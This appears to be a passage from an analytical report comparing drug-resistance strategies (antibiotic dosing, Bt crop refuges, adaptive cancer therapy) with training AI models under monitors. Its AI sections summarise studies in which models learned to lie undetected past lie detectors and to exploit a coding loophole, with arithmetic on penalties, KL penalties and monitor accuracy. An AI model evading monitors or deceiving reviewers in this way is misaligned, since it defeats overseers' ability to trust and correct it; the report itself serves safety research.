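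The second reason depends on the mutant selection window, the range of drug concentrations that stop susceptible microbes but let partly resistant ones grow. Its upper edge is the mutant prevention concentration, the lowest concentration that stops every microbe with a single resistance mutation. Above that, a microbe needs two mutations at once to grow, which is very rare for the same reason that bacteria seldom resist two drugs at once.

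Suppose a drug stops susceptible bacteria at 1 milligram per litre and single mutants at 8. A steady concentration of 4 favours the mutants, while a steady 10 stops both. But when treatment ends and the drug leaves the body, even the higher concentration falls through the window between 8 and 1. That takes three half-lives, which is six hours for a drug with a half-life of two hours and six weeks for one with a half-life of two weeks. Aggressive treatment therefore aims to leave no microbes alive by the time the concentration falls to 8.

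Doctors cannot always give enough of a drug to stop resistant mutants from growing. Day and Read note that the concentration needed to do this, called the mutant prevention concentration, is higher than patients can tolerate for most individual tuberculosis drugs.

### How a high dose helps resistant microbes

*The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (Read, Day and Huijben, 2011) argues that high doses have a second effect, which it illustrates with malaria. Before treatment, susceptible parasites keep resistant ones scarce, probably by competing for red blood cells and by provoking an immune response that attacks both. A high dose kills the susceptible parasites and leaves the resistant ones free to multiply, which is called competitive release. This could double the number of resistant parasites if the two strains were equally common, and could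 increase their transmission more than a hundredfold if resistant parasites made up less than 1% of the infection.

Read and colleagues accept that high doses reduce the number of new mutations. But a malaria infection may contain about 10¹² parasites when treatment begins, enough for every possible single mutation to have occurred already. They still think aggressive treatment is probably wise for HIV, which mutates so readily that new mutations are a major threat to the patient. The case for aggressive treatment is weaker when most patients catch resistant strains from other people.

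*Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (Huijben, Bell and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of the argument in mice. The researchers infected each mouse with many susceptible malaria parasites and a few resistant ones, then gave some mice a small dose for one day and others a dose twice as large for five or seven days. Resistant parasites barely grew in untreated mice. The estimated chance that a mouse would pass resistant parasites to a mosquito was negligible after the light treatment and about 160 times higher after the aggressive one. The mice on aggressive treatment were no healthier.

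This is strong evidence of competitive release, but the experiment could not show the main benefit of a high dose, which is preventing resistance from arising, because the researchers put resistant parasites into every mouse. They used one drug in one animal model and made no clinical recommendations.

Similar reasoning supports containing some infections instead of trying to eliminate them. In *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) calculate that containment can sometimes more than double the time before treatment fails, even when resistance doesn't make the pathogen less fit.

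### The curve of risk against dose

Day and Read combine the two effects in one equation. The probability that resistance emerges in a patient is approximately

1 − e^(−H), where H = D + S

D is the risk from mutants that arise during treatment. It is the integral of λπ over the whole course, where λ is the rate at which new mutants appear and π is the chance that each one survives and multiplies. S is the risk from the n resistant microbes present at the start, and equals −n ln(1 − π), with π taken at the start of treatment.

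A higher dose lowers λ because it leaves fewer susceptible microbes to mutate. It raises π because it removes competitors. Only at extreme doses does π fall again, when the drug stops even the resistant microbes. Invented numbers show the resulting curve:

| Dose | New mutants expected | Chance that each survives | Risk with no resistant microbe at the start | Risk with one at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
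| None | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest effective | 4 | 5% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 2 | 40% | 55% | 73% |
| Largest tolerable | 0.2 | 60% | 11% | 65% |
| Too toxic to use | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the dose increases, the risk of resistance rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. The largest tolerable dose is the safest effective one if no resistant microbe is present at the start, but the smallest effective dose is safer if even one is present.

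Day and Read conclude that the best dose is at one end of the therapeutic window, the range between the smallest effective dose and the largest tolerable one. Doctors who choose a cautious dose in the middle may be choosing the worst one. Researchers would need to measure the risk only at the two ends, which would make clinical trials simpler.

Many laboratory studies have found the inverted U, but it is harder to see in animals. *Effect of drug dose and timing of treatment* describes a malaria experiment in mice that did not find lower resistance at high doses. The drug's solvent was toxic, so the researchers could not test whether resistance would fall at even higher doses.

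Some of the disagreement is about when resistance has emerged. Ankomah and Levin's model favoured high doses, but they counted resistance as having emerged when the first resistant microbe appeared. Day and Read count it only once resistant microbes are numerous enough to cause symptoms or spread. They also limit their argument to resistance that no tolerable dose can suppress. They agree that aggressive treatment works when a tolerable dose also kills the mutants, as HIV drug combinations do when patients take them reliably. Farmers can also combine a high dose with refuges.

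### Trials of shorter courses

Another way to make antibiotic treatment less aggressive is to shorten it. The BALANCE trial, as summarised by Marschner, compared 7 days of antibiotics with 14 in 3,608 patients with bloodstream infections at 74 hospitals in seven countries. Within 90 days, 14.5% of the 7-day group and 16.1% of the 14-day group had died. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.0 percentage points lower with the short course to 0.8 points higher, which established that the short course was not meaningfully worse. The trial excluded patients with severely weakened immune systems and those infected with *Staphylococcus aureus*, among others.

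Doctors treated 23.1% of the 7-day group for longer than planned, which could have hidden a difference between the groups. But according to CIDRAP's *Trial supports shorter antibiotic treatment for bloodstream infections*, the result held when the researchers counted only patients who followed the assigned plan.

BALANCE provides less evidence about resistance, because few patients in either group acquired resistant bacteria. *Antibiotic treatment for 7 days versus 14 days in patients*, a meta-analysis that includes BALANCE, found no significant difference in resistance either, but warns that the trials may still be too small to show even whether treatment length affects deaths. Observational studies do link shorter courses with less resistance, according to *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit*. None of these trials tested the inverted U, which is about the drug's concentration,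 not the number of days. But they show that doctors can often reduce antibiotic exposure without harming the patient.

### Accuracy and penalty both resemble dose

An AI check has two settings that resemble dose. One is its accuracy, especially its true positive rate (the share of misbehaviour it flags), and the other is the size of the penalty for each flag. A developer can change each independently.

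The earlier invented example shows why they differ. Half of the model's answers start as cheats, the monitor flags nine-tenths of them, and unflagged cheats earn 1 point against an average of 0.6 for honest attempts. After five updates, the outcome depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty for a flagged answer | Unflagged cheating | All cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 84% |
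| 0.4 | 40% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |

A heavier penalty makes unflagged cheating more common, because it takes probability away from flagged cheating and some of that goes to unflagged cheating. This is a form of competitive release. Honest answers also gain some of the freed probability, so total cheating falls rather than following an inverted U. The example would still have misled a developer who looked only at what the monitor flagged.

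Once flagged cheating has almost gone, a heavier penalty achieves little more, but a more accurate check would still reduce total cheating. If the monitor flagged 99% of cheats instead of 90%, with a penalty of 0.8, total cheating after five updates would be about 12%.

The monitor catches some real cheats only part of the time, and a heavier penalty helps against those. The penalty's effect therefore depends on whether the model can find kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor almost never flags.

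### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's finance chief asks about rumours of a problem with its app. The truthful answer describes an incident recorded in the company's log, and the lie says nothing unusual happened.

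The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a probe as a lie detector. They then simulated two kinds of reviewer to label the rest. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie if nobody warns them about it, while expensive reviewers spot the lie but see only the answers that the detector flags. This gave three scores:

- 2 for an undetected lie
- 1 for a truthful answer
- −1 for a detected lie

For each pair of answers, the simulation then chose a winner at random, with the probability of choosing the lie set to e^L / (e^L + e^T), where L and T are the scores of the lie and the truth. An undetected lie wins about 73% of the time and a detected one about 12%. (The paper's text gives 5% for a detected lie, but its formula gives 12%.)

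Cundy and Gleave trained models on these choices in two ways, mostly using a Llama model with eight billion parameters. In GRPO, a reward model first learned to predict the reviewers' choices. The main model then wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward model scored them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the main model directly on the stored pairs, without generating new answers. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the finished models lied, and agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

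With GRPO, the lying rate changed abruptly with the detector's true positive rate. Below about 70 to 75%, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers. In one run with a 57% detector, 93% of the answers were lies, compared with 8% in a run with a 95% detector. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates, and their lying rate rose only gradually as the detector became weaker. The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers before this training.

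Making a detector more sensitive also raises more false alarms, which limit how strict a check can be, much as toxicity limits a drug's dose. This detector caught about 70% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, about 90% when it wrongly flagged 1%, and more than 99% only when it wrongly flagged over 10%.

### Why lying paid when the detector caught most lies

If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average lie earns

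2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

A truthful answer earns 1, so lying earns more on average only if the detection rate d is below one third. At 70%, a lie earns −0.1 on average. By this calculation, models trained with a 70% detector should have been honest.

But the true positive rate applies to the lies in the dataset, which other language models wrote. GRPO lets a model try different lies and reinforces those that score best. If the reward model has learned which lies pass, the trained model shifts towards them, and the detection rate for its own lies falls towards zero. Each lie then gets a reward close to 2. The models that lied most did evade the detector almost every time at the threshold used in training.

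Besides changing the average reward, a better detector leaves the reward model fewer examples from which to learn which lies pass. Among 60,000 lies, a 70% detector misses 18,000 and a 99% detector misses 600. A high dose of antibiotic similarly leaves few mutants alive. But this protection depends on the reward model learning poorly from few examples. When Cundy and Gleave gave a reward model the true scores instead of the noisy choices, the detector needed a higher true positive rate to produce honest models. The threshold of 70 to 75% is therefore specific to their set-up, and a more capable reward model could raise it.

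DPO models had less opportunity to find lies that pass, because they saw only one lie per question. They behaved more as if copying how often the reviewers preferred lies. With an 82% detector, the reviewers would prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and a DPO model trained with that detector lied in 15% of its answers. However, DPO usually produces less capable models than methods like GRPO.

The detector scores also contained some evidence of the GRPO models' lies. Cundy and Gleave examined 100 answers from the model that lied 93% of the time. Almost all scored just low enough to pass, but many scored much higher than truthful answers do. A stricter threshold would have caught many of these lies but also caused more false alarms. It would work badly for the DPO model, because that model's truthful answers also had raised scores.

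This result resembles partial antibiotic resistance, where a higher dose still works. A developer could therefore set a stricter threshold for evaluation than for training. But both would use the same probe, so the evaluation would not be an independent check.

### How the KL penalty limits evasion

Cundy and Gleave also used a KL penalty to keep their GRPO models close to a reference version. They trained these models to maximise

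J = R − β D(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π the model in training, π₀ the reference model and D the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the amount of lying depended strongly on β. When β was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. As β increased, lying fell towards zero. With a detector that caught 90% of lies, β made much less difference, probably because there were too few successful lies for the reward model to learn from. β made no significant difference to DPO models.

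A standard result shows why β can matter so much. If training reaches the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(R/β). Suppose the reference model gives 99% truthful answers, which earn a reward of 1, and 1% lies that always pass, which earn 2. After training, the share of lies would be about 3% with β at 1, 60% at 0.2 and 99.6% at 0.1. Real runs may differ from these figures, because a learned reward model may score the two kinds of answer closer together and training may stop early.

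A KL penalty has no close equivalent in antibiotic dosing. It limits how much more common training can make a rare answer, whether or not the check flags that answer. It therefore helps against evasion, but only if the reference model is honest. A strong KL penalty also restricts what else the model can learn, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that one would be practical for developers of the largest models.

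They list other limits too. They used a single dataset, and their simulated reviewers followed a fixed rule that judged answers only on whether they were true. The detector's training examples also closely matched the data they used it on. They recommend a true positive rate above 90%, methods that explore less, such as DPO, a strong KL penalty to an honest model, and a separate held-out monitor.

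### Larger models

In a follow-up at FAR.AI, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models of up to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted β during each run to keep the KL divergence near 0.15, so that models of different sizes could move about equally far from their reference versions. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the dataset, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model (one billion parameters) to 14% in the largest.

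The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still far more than a 1% miss rate might suggest. Larger models did better because their reference models lied less to begin with. With weaker detectors, their reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly than those of smaller models, but the lower starting rate of lying made up for this. The researchers ran few experiments at the largest size and did not test reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

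Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version that gives every flagged answer a low score without asking an expensive reviewer, so truthful answers flagged by mistake score low too. An early test by Cundy and Gleave had suggested that this might bring lying back at very high true positive rates. In the larger study, however, both versions ended with about 10 to 20% undetected lies when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

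Detectors trained on a different dataset still kept the rate of undetected lying low, but false alarms became a serious problem. With Qwen models, these detectors wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at a 90% true positive rate. In one test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on other models' answers wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Developers would therefore need to train detectors on examples that resemble the answers they plan to check.

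In both FAR.AI studies, the detector affected only the labels. A probe that penalises answers directly during reinforcement learning creates more pressure to evade it. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found evasion in that setting but could prevent it with a strong enough KL penalty or probe penalty. This is the most direct support for heavy penalties, although it also shows that weaker ones can fail.

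### Penalising cheats or discarding them

Researchers compared penalties with screening, a milder method that discards flagged answers before each update. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on difficult programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. Without a monitor, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems. The researchers then ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

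With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating near zero, while screening left it at 0.9%. Some cheating probably remained because screening never discouraged related behaviour, such as trying to use the loophole in an answer that was correct anyway. The difference was larger with imperfect monitors, where cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

Penalties damaged programming skill more when the monitor was inaccurate, because they punished honest answers that it wrongly flagged. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties. One monitor, a language model acting as a judge, was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95% of cheats. Using it for penalties still kept cheating low but considerably reduced skill. When it was used for screening, two of the three runs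 ended in widespread cheating. A monitor's true positive rate, the share of cheats it catches, therefore matters most for suppressing cheating, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide to it.

One penalty run failed because the penalty was too small. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting another 0.5, so an unflagged cheat earned 3.5. The penalty was 3, which left a flagged cheat with 0.5. Since the monitor caught 90% of cheats, the average cheat earned

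0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that failed earned 0.5, so cheating was the better choice on problems the model could not yet solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1. This heavier penalty should work because the researchers had made the monitor err at random, so no kind of cheat was sure to pass. However, it would also have punished wrongly flagged honest answers more severely.

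Screening failed in a different way. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of all answers, so few were left to train on in each update. The cheats it missed had much more influence as a result. This resembles competitive release, except that the monitor's false alarms had also removed honest answers.

The monitors' accuracy also fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training in the runs that ended in cheating, while it changed little in the other runs. The models might have learned to evade the monitors, but too few runs ended in cheating to be sure.

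## The case for leaving part of the population untreated

A high dose kills the susceptible organisms and leaves any resistant survivors without competitors. Farmers who grow insect-killing crops therefore leave some land untreated, so that susceptible insects live there and breed with the resistant survivors. Some cancer doctors also keep drug-sensitive tumour cells alive, but they do it to crowd out the resistant ones.

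### How a refuge dilutes resistance

*Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, is a soil bacterium whose proteins poison certain insects. Seed companies have put the genes for these proteins into corn, cotton and other crops, so insects that eat the plants also eat the toxin. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik recalls in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (2025) that experts' models predicted pests could become resistant in as little as three years. According to Knowable Magazine, entomologists persuaded the US Environmental Protection Agency to act before that happened. From the late 1990s, the agency required companies selling Bt crops to have plans for farmers to keep growing some non-Bt plants.

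The reasoning depends on insects inheriting two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 of some gene gives resistance. This is at the upper end of the range that *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance* cites for two moth species before Bt crops arrived, 0.01% to 0.1%. If the insects mate at random, the chance of inheriting two resistant copies is 0.001², or one in a million, and the chance of inheriting exactly one is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about two in a thousand. Almost all the resistant copies are therefore in insects that have only one.

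A high dose means enough toxin to kill the single-copy insects too, or at least 95% of them, according to *Biotechnology and Solutions*. Suppose the crop kills them all, and 100 million larvae hatch, 80 million on Bt plants and 20 million in the refuge. About 80 larvae survive on the Bt plants, each with two resistant copies, while 20 million moths emerge from the refuge. If the moths mix freely, nearly all of the 80 mate with susceptible partners. Their offspring have one resistant copy each and die if they hatch on a Bt plant. The share of resistant copies rises only from 0.1% to 0.1004%. Without a refuge, the few survivors could mate only with one another, and all their offspring would be resistant.

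If f is the refuge's share of the insects and q is the share of gene copies that are resistant, then the share in the next generation is

q′ = q(f + (1 − f)q) / (f + (1 − f)q²)

The table applies this rule, and the matching rules for weaker doses, from a starting share of 0.1%, assuming that resistance does not reduce fitness.

| Refuge | Single-copy insects that die on the crop | Generations until half the gene copies are resistant |
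|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | About 260 |
| 5% | All | About 60 |
| 20% | 95% | About 25 |
| 20% | None | 6 |
| 5% | None | 3 |

For an insect with five generations a year, 260 generations take about 50 years and six take just over a year. Even a 5% survival rate among insects with one copy of the resistance gene removes most of the benefit, because they far outnumber insects with two.

*High-Dose Assessment of Transgenic Insect-Resistant Maize Events against Major Lepidopteran Pests* lists three conditions for the refuge strategy: a dose that kills nearly all insects with one copy of a resistance gene, resistance that starts out very rare, and random mating between moths from the crop and moths from the refuge. The refuge must also be large enough. Refuges can help even when some of these ideal conditions aren't met. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton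 bollworm*, for example, concerns a pest that can survive with only one copy of a resistance gene.

### Pink bollworm in three countries

In *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023), Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed the first 25 years of Bt crops and counted 73 cases, each covering one pest's response to one toxin in one country. In 30 cases the pest had not become less susceptible, and in 17 there were early signs of resistance but no reports of crops failing. The other 26 had reached practical resistance, which means that more than half the insects in some population are resistant and the crop protects less well in the field. There were three such cases in 2005 and at least 31 by September 2025.

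Tabashnik finds that resistance has evolved more slowly where refuges are abundant and where resistance is recessive, so that an insect needs two copies of the gene to survive. Countries with large refuges may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the refuges caused the delay. The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds mainly on cotton, offers a closer comparison because the same pest was exposed to Bt cotton in the United States, China and India.

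Indian farmers planted few refuges, and the pink bollworm became resistant to both toxins in their cotton within ten years. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and then fell. Tabashnik and Carrière (2019), in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, attribute the decline to Chinese farmers' switch to seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, which leaves a quarter of the plants in each field without the toxin. The farmers seem to have chosen the seed for its short-term economic and agronomic benefits, and they did not know they were creating a refuge.

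Arizona's farmers planted refuges from 1996 to 2005, and the pest stayed susceptible. This is surprising because resistance was not rare. Tests in 1997 put the resistant share of gene copies at 16% (confidence interval 5% to 26%). By the formula above, a 30% refuge should have kept that share below half for only about four generations.

The formula leaves out the fitness cost of resistance, which was large. Experiments suggested that, compared with a susceptible pink bollworm on ordinary cotton, a resistant one reproduced 46% as well on ordinary cotton and 16% as well on Bt cotton. With a refuge share of f, a resistant insect's average success was therefore 0.46f + 0.16(1 − f), and a susceptible insect's was f. The two are equal when f is about 23%. Arizona's farmers kept more than 25% of their cotton free of Bt throughout those years, so on these estimates resistance was a net handicap and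 should have declined. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* links such costs to slower resistance in Bt crops more generally.

Starting in 2006, Arizona replaced most of its refuges with sterile moths, releasing 11.4 billion from aircraft by 2014. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one has no offspring. Inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 cotton bolls between 2010 and 2018, and the US government declared the pest eradicated. Refuges can explain the first ten years of this success but not the eradication.

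India's cotton farmers are now looking for new toxins. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) reports that a study backed by the seed industry found unauthorised cotton on 24% to 30% of the country's cotton area. Farmers grow it mainly for weed control, but those in Rajasthan increasingly want another illegal seed to fight pink bollworm. Nearly 42% of the samples in the study contained a Bt gene that India has never approved.

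### Rootworm, and why farmers skip the refuge

Western corn rootworm is a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots. The Bt corn that targets it does not deliver a high dose, so insects with one copy of a resistance gene can survive on it. Farmers first planted this corn in 2003, and researchers have reported resistance since 2009. In *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm*, Gassmann, Brenizer and colleagues (2025) found that resistance to one Bt toxin and then to another rose steadily over time, even though the official strategy included refuges. They recommend larger refuges where resistance has already appeared. In *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, Tabashnik and Carrière (2025) similarly advise planting more corn without rootworm toxins and rotating crops.

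Farmers have mostly done the opposite and overplanted rootworm-resistant corn. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) describes an analysis of 12 years of data from ten states. From 2014 to 2016, rootworm reduced yields by an estimated 47.5 bushels per acre in western Corn Belt states and 8.5 in eastern ones, yet farmers in both regions used rootworm-resistant corn at similar rates. Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* puts the cost of this overuse to farmers at $1.6 billion.

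Farmers overuse Bt seed partly because each farmer who plants it gets the protection, while everyone bears the loss when pests become resistant. But the study found that many farmers planted more of it than was best even for their own profits. Companies also bundle rootworm toxins with the highest-yielding varieties, so farmers who want the yield may have to buy the toxins too.

Seed companies have tried to make refuges automatic by mixing ordinary seed into each bag of Bt seed. Vyavhare, Buntin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of structured and seed-blend refuges for corn earworm*, compared these blends with separate blocks of ordinary corn in Texas and Georgia. In four field experiments, blends with 20% ordinary seed produced 61% to 91% of the moths expected from that share. Larvae can crawl from an ordinary plant to a Bt plant and die there, and pollen from Bt plants can put toxin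 into the kernels of ordinary ones. In the cotton-growing south, farmers who plant blends must also plant a separate refuge, but surveys suggest that only about 10% do.

Even the best-known success has begun to weaken. Bt corn controlled the European corn borer for more than 25 years, until researchers found resistance to one toxin in Nova Scotia in 2018. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* (Smith, Farhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the first resistance to two more toxins, in plots across Canada. Companies had looked for resistance mainly where farmers grew a lot of Bt corn, since selection should be strongest there, but it turned up in areas with relatively little corn, where nobody had been testing.

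### Keeping sensitive cancer cells alive

A doctor who spares some tumour cells has to rely on competition, because tumour cells don't mate. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* describes this approach, called adaptive therapy. Resistant cells compete with sensitive ones for space and resources, and resistance may put them at a disadvantage without the drug. The doctor therefore shrinks the tumour only partly, then pauses treatment to let the sensitive cells grow back. The aim is to control the cancer for longer, mainly when a cure is unlikely.

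Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, model this with equations from ecology. In simplified form, the number of resistant cells, R, changes at the rate

dR/dt = rR(1 − (R + αS)/K)

where S is the number of sensitive cells, r is the fastest rate at which resistant cells can grow, and K is the number of cells the tumour can support. α measures how strongly a sensitive cell holds back resistant cells, compared with the effect of another resistant cell. Suppose K is 10,000, α is 1.5 and there are 100 resistant cells. Beside 5,000 sensitive cells, they grow at 24% of their fastest rate. Beside 8,000, they decline. If the drug kills every sensitive cell, they grow at 99% of their fastest rate.

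The trial enrolled 17 men with advanced prostate cancer whose disease had responded to the drug abiraterone. Doctors stopped the drug once PSA, a blood marker of the tumour, had fallen below half its starting level, and resumed it when PSA returned to the starting level. A comparison group of 16 men took abiraterone continuously. The cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in the adaptive group and 14.3 months in the comparison group. Median survival was 58.5 months in the adaptive group and 31.3 months in the comparison group. Men in the adaptive group spent an average of 46% of the time off the drug.

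The differences are large, but the trial was small and not randomised. The researchers took the comparison patients from the hospital's records, and those men had chosen standard treatment. The definition of progression may also have favoured the adaptive group. A man whose scans got worse during a break could restart the drug and, if he responded, return to the cycle, whereas men on continuous treatment had no breaks. The definition could not explain the difference in survival, but differences between the groups could. Another researcher, Hitesh Mistry, had already criticised the analysis and reporting of the trial's earlier results, and Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) replied in *Response to Mistry*.

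Pausing treatment is not enough on its own. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* notes that earlier trials of intermittent hormone therapy found little or no difference from continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues attribute one large trial's result to its schedule, which gave patients eight months of treatment before their first break. Their simulations suggest that few sensitive cells were left by then to compete with the resistant ones. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the people who designed the rival schedule, and only a randomised trial of adaptive therapy could test it properly.

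### A reference model as a refuge

AI developers could do the equivalent of leaving part of a population untreated in at least three ways: pulling the model towards a reference version, exempting some training samples from the penalty, or tolerating cheating that the monitor can see. All three comparisons are inferences. Cundy and Gleave found that a strong KL penalty, which is a form of the first method, could prevent undetected lying, but they did not describe it as a refuge. This report supports the other two only with arithmetic.

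The KL penalty most closely resembles a refuge. The reference model preserves behaviour from before reinforcement learning, and the penalty, a term in the training objective, keeps pulling the current model back towards it, much as refuge moths dilute resistance in every generation by mating with resistant ones. Unlike a real refuge, which slowly picks up resistant genes from its neighbours, the reference stays fixed. A developer loses this advantage by replacing the reference with the current model partway through training.

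Evasion has to be rare at the start, as resistance does. In the earlier invented example, an unflagged cheat earns 0.4 points more than the average honest attempt. If each kind of answer counts at its average reward, the ratio of unflagged cheats to honest answers at the optimum is

ratio in the reference model × e^(0.4/β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reference model produces one unflagged cheat for every ten honest answers, β must be above 0.17 to keep honest answers in the majority of the two. If it produces one for every 10,000, a much weaker penalty, with β at 0.043, is enough.

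The reference model may itself have learned to lie. Cundy and Gleave made their reference model by fine-tuning on the answers that their simulated reviewers preferred. With a detector that caught 70% of lies, their scoring rule implies that about 30% of those preferred answers were lies. This is like planting a refuge where many of the insects are already resistant. A model from before any such training would be a cleaner reference, but the KL penalty would then also limit more of the changes the developer wants.

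### Training samples without a penalty

The most literal way to copy a refuge would be to switch off the monitor's penalty for some training samples. This arrangement has no equivalent of mating, because one model is not an interbreeding population. On the exempt samples, every cheat earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.6, so training favors cheating.

On average, exempting samples at random has the same effect as lowering the penalty. If the developer in the example exempts half of them, the average penalty for a flagged cheat falls from 0.8 to 0.4. As with any lighter penalty, unflagged cheating then takes a smaller share, but total cheating is higher, at 69% after five updates instead of 56%.

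In Arizona, resistant insects did less than half as well as susceptible ones in the refuge. A similar refuge for AI training would be a set of samples on which cheating does worse than honesty, such as programming problems with tests so thorough that no cheat can pass. If these made up more than 40% of the samples, an unflagged cheat would earn less than 0.6 on average, and training would favor honest answers. But the benefit would come from the better tests, which are another check. It would also extend to the remaining problems only if the model treated both kinds alike. A model that could tell them apart might be honest on the well-tested problems and cheat on the rest, as if the insects in the refuge never mixed with those on the crop.

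### Leaving visible cheating in place

Adaptive therapy suggests a different policy of tolerating the cheating that a monitor can flag, so that unflagged cheating gains less. The possible answers to a prompt do compete during training, because their probabilities add up to one. Any share that flagged cheats keep is therefore unavailable to other answers.

GRPO makes the effect stronger because it scores each answer against the others in its group. Suppose a group of eight answers contains seven flagged cheats and one unflagged cheat. With a penalty of 0.8, the flagged cheats each receive a reward of 0.2 and the unflagged one receives 1, which gives it a large advantage of about 2.6. With no penalty, all eight get 1 and the group has no effect on the model. Tolerating visible cheating can therefore remove the pressure to find forms of cheating that the monitor misses.

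But visible cheating competes with honest answers too. The next table continues the invented example for ten updates, using its simpler rule of multiplying each share by its average reward. The last column counts only the answers the monitor would not flag.

| Policy | Honest | Flagged cheating | Unflagged cheating | Cheats among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty throughout | 6% | Under 1% | 94% | 94% |
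| Penalty for the last five updates only | 6% | Under 1% | 94% | 94% |
| No penalty | 1% | 89% | 10% | 94% |

The ratio of unflagged cheats to honest answers grows by the same factor at every update, whatever happens to the flagged cheats. If flagged cheats aren't penalized, unflagged ones make up a smaller share of all answers. But if a developer later blocked everything the monitor flagged, unflagged cheats would make up the same 94% of the remaining answers.

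A doctor can accept a stable tumour full of drug-sensitive cells if the patient lives longer, but a developer who tolerates cheating gets it in place of the honest answers they want. Adaptive therapy is also meant for patients who probably cannot be cured, while a developer can often discard a model and start again. If so, it may be useful to leave visible cheating alone during a trial run, because it shows which problems have loopholes. The developer can then fix those problems and train a new model on them.

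## The case that the comparison misleads

A developer who finds loopholes during a trial run can fix them and train a new model, but a doctor can't restart an infection. The comparison with medicine also fits poorly with how training changes a model. If these differences matter enough, rules about doses, combinations and schedules could mislead developers who trust them because they worked against bacteria.

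### Gradient updates and random mutations

A mutation is no more likely to happen because it would help the bacterium. A training update, by contrast, uses a gradient, which gives how much a small change to each of the model's parameters would raise or lower the reward. The update then moves all the parameters at once in a direction that should raise the reward.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed that the two processes are more closely related than they look. They analysed a network that changes only by trial and error. Each step adds a small random number to every parameter. The network keeps the change if it lowers the loss (the quantity that training minimises), and otherwise keeps it with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows. For very small mutations, the average change per step is

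−(βσ²/2) ∇U

where U is the loss, ∇U is its gradient, σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly selection rejects harmful ones. On average, then, blind mutation with selection moves in the same direction as gradient descent.

But mutation is far slower than gradient descent. A random change to N parameters typically has about 1/√N of its length in the direction of the gradient. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is about one part in 90,000, and half of all random changes go the wrong way. Even if selection kept every helpful change, mutation would need more than 200,000 attempts to match one gradient step of the same length. The equivalence also covers only small changes to a single network, while a bacterium can gain resistance in one large step by picking up a plasmid.

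Bacteria have to wait for a resistance mutation to arise by chance. If one arises once in 100 million divisions, a population of a million bacteria will take about 100 generations to produce the first. Gradient updates can start changing a model as soon as a small change to its parameters affects the reward.

Small gains are also more likely to survive in training than in bacterial evolution. A new mutant that reproduces 1% faster than its neighbours has only about a 2% probability of establishing itself, because its few early descendants usually die out by chance. A gradient update can combine slight improvements in millions of parameters, although noise in the sampled rewards may still mask some of them.

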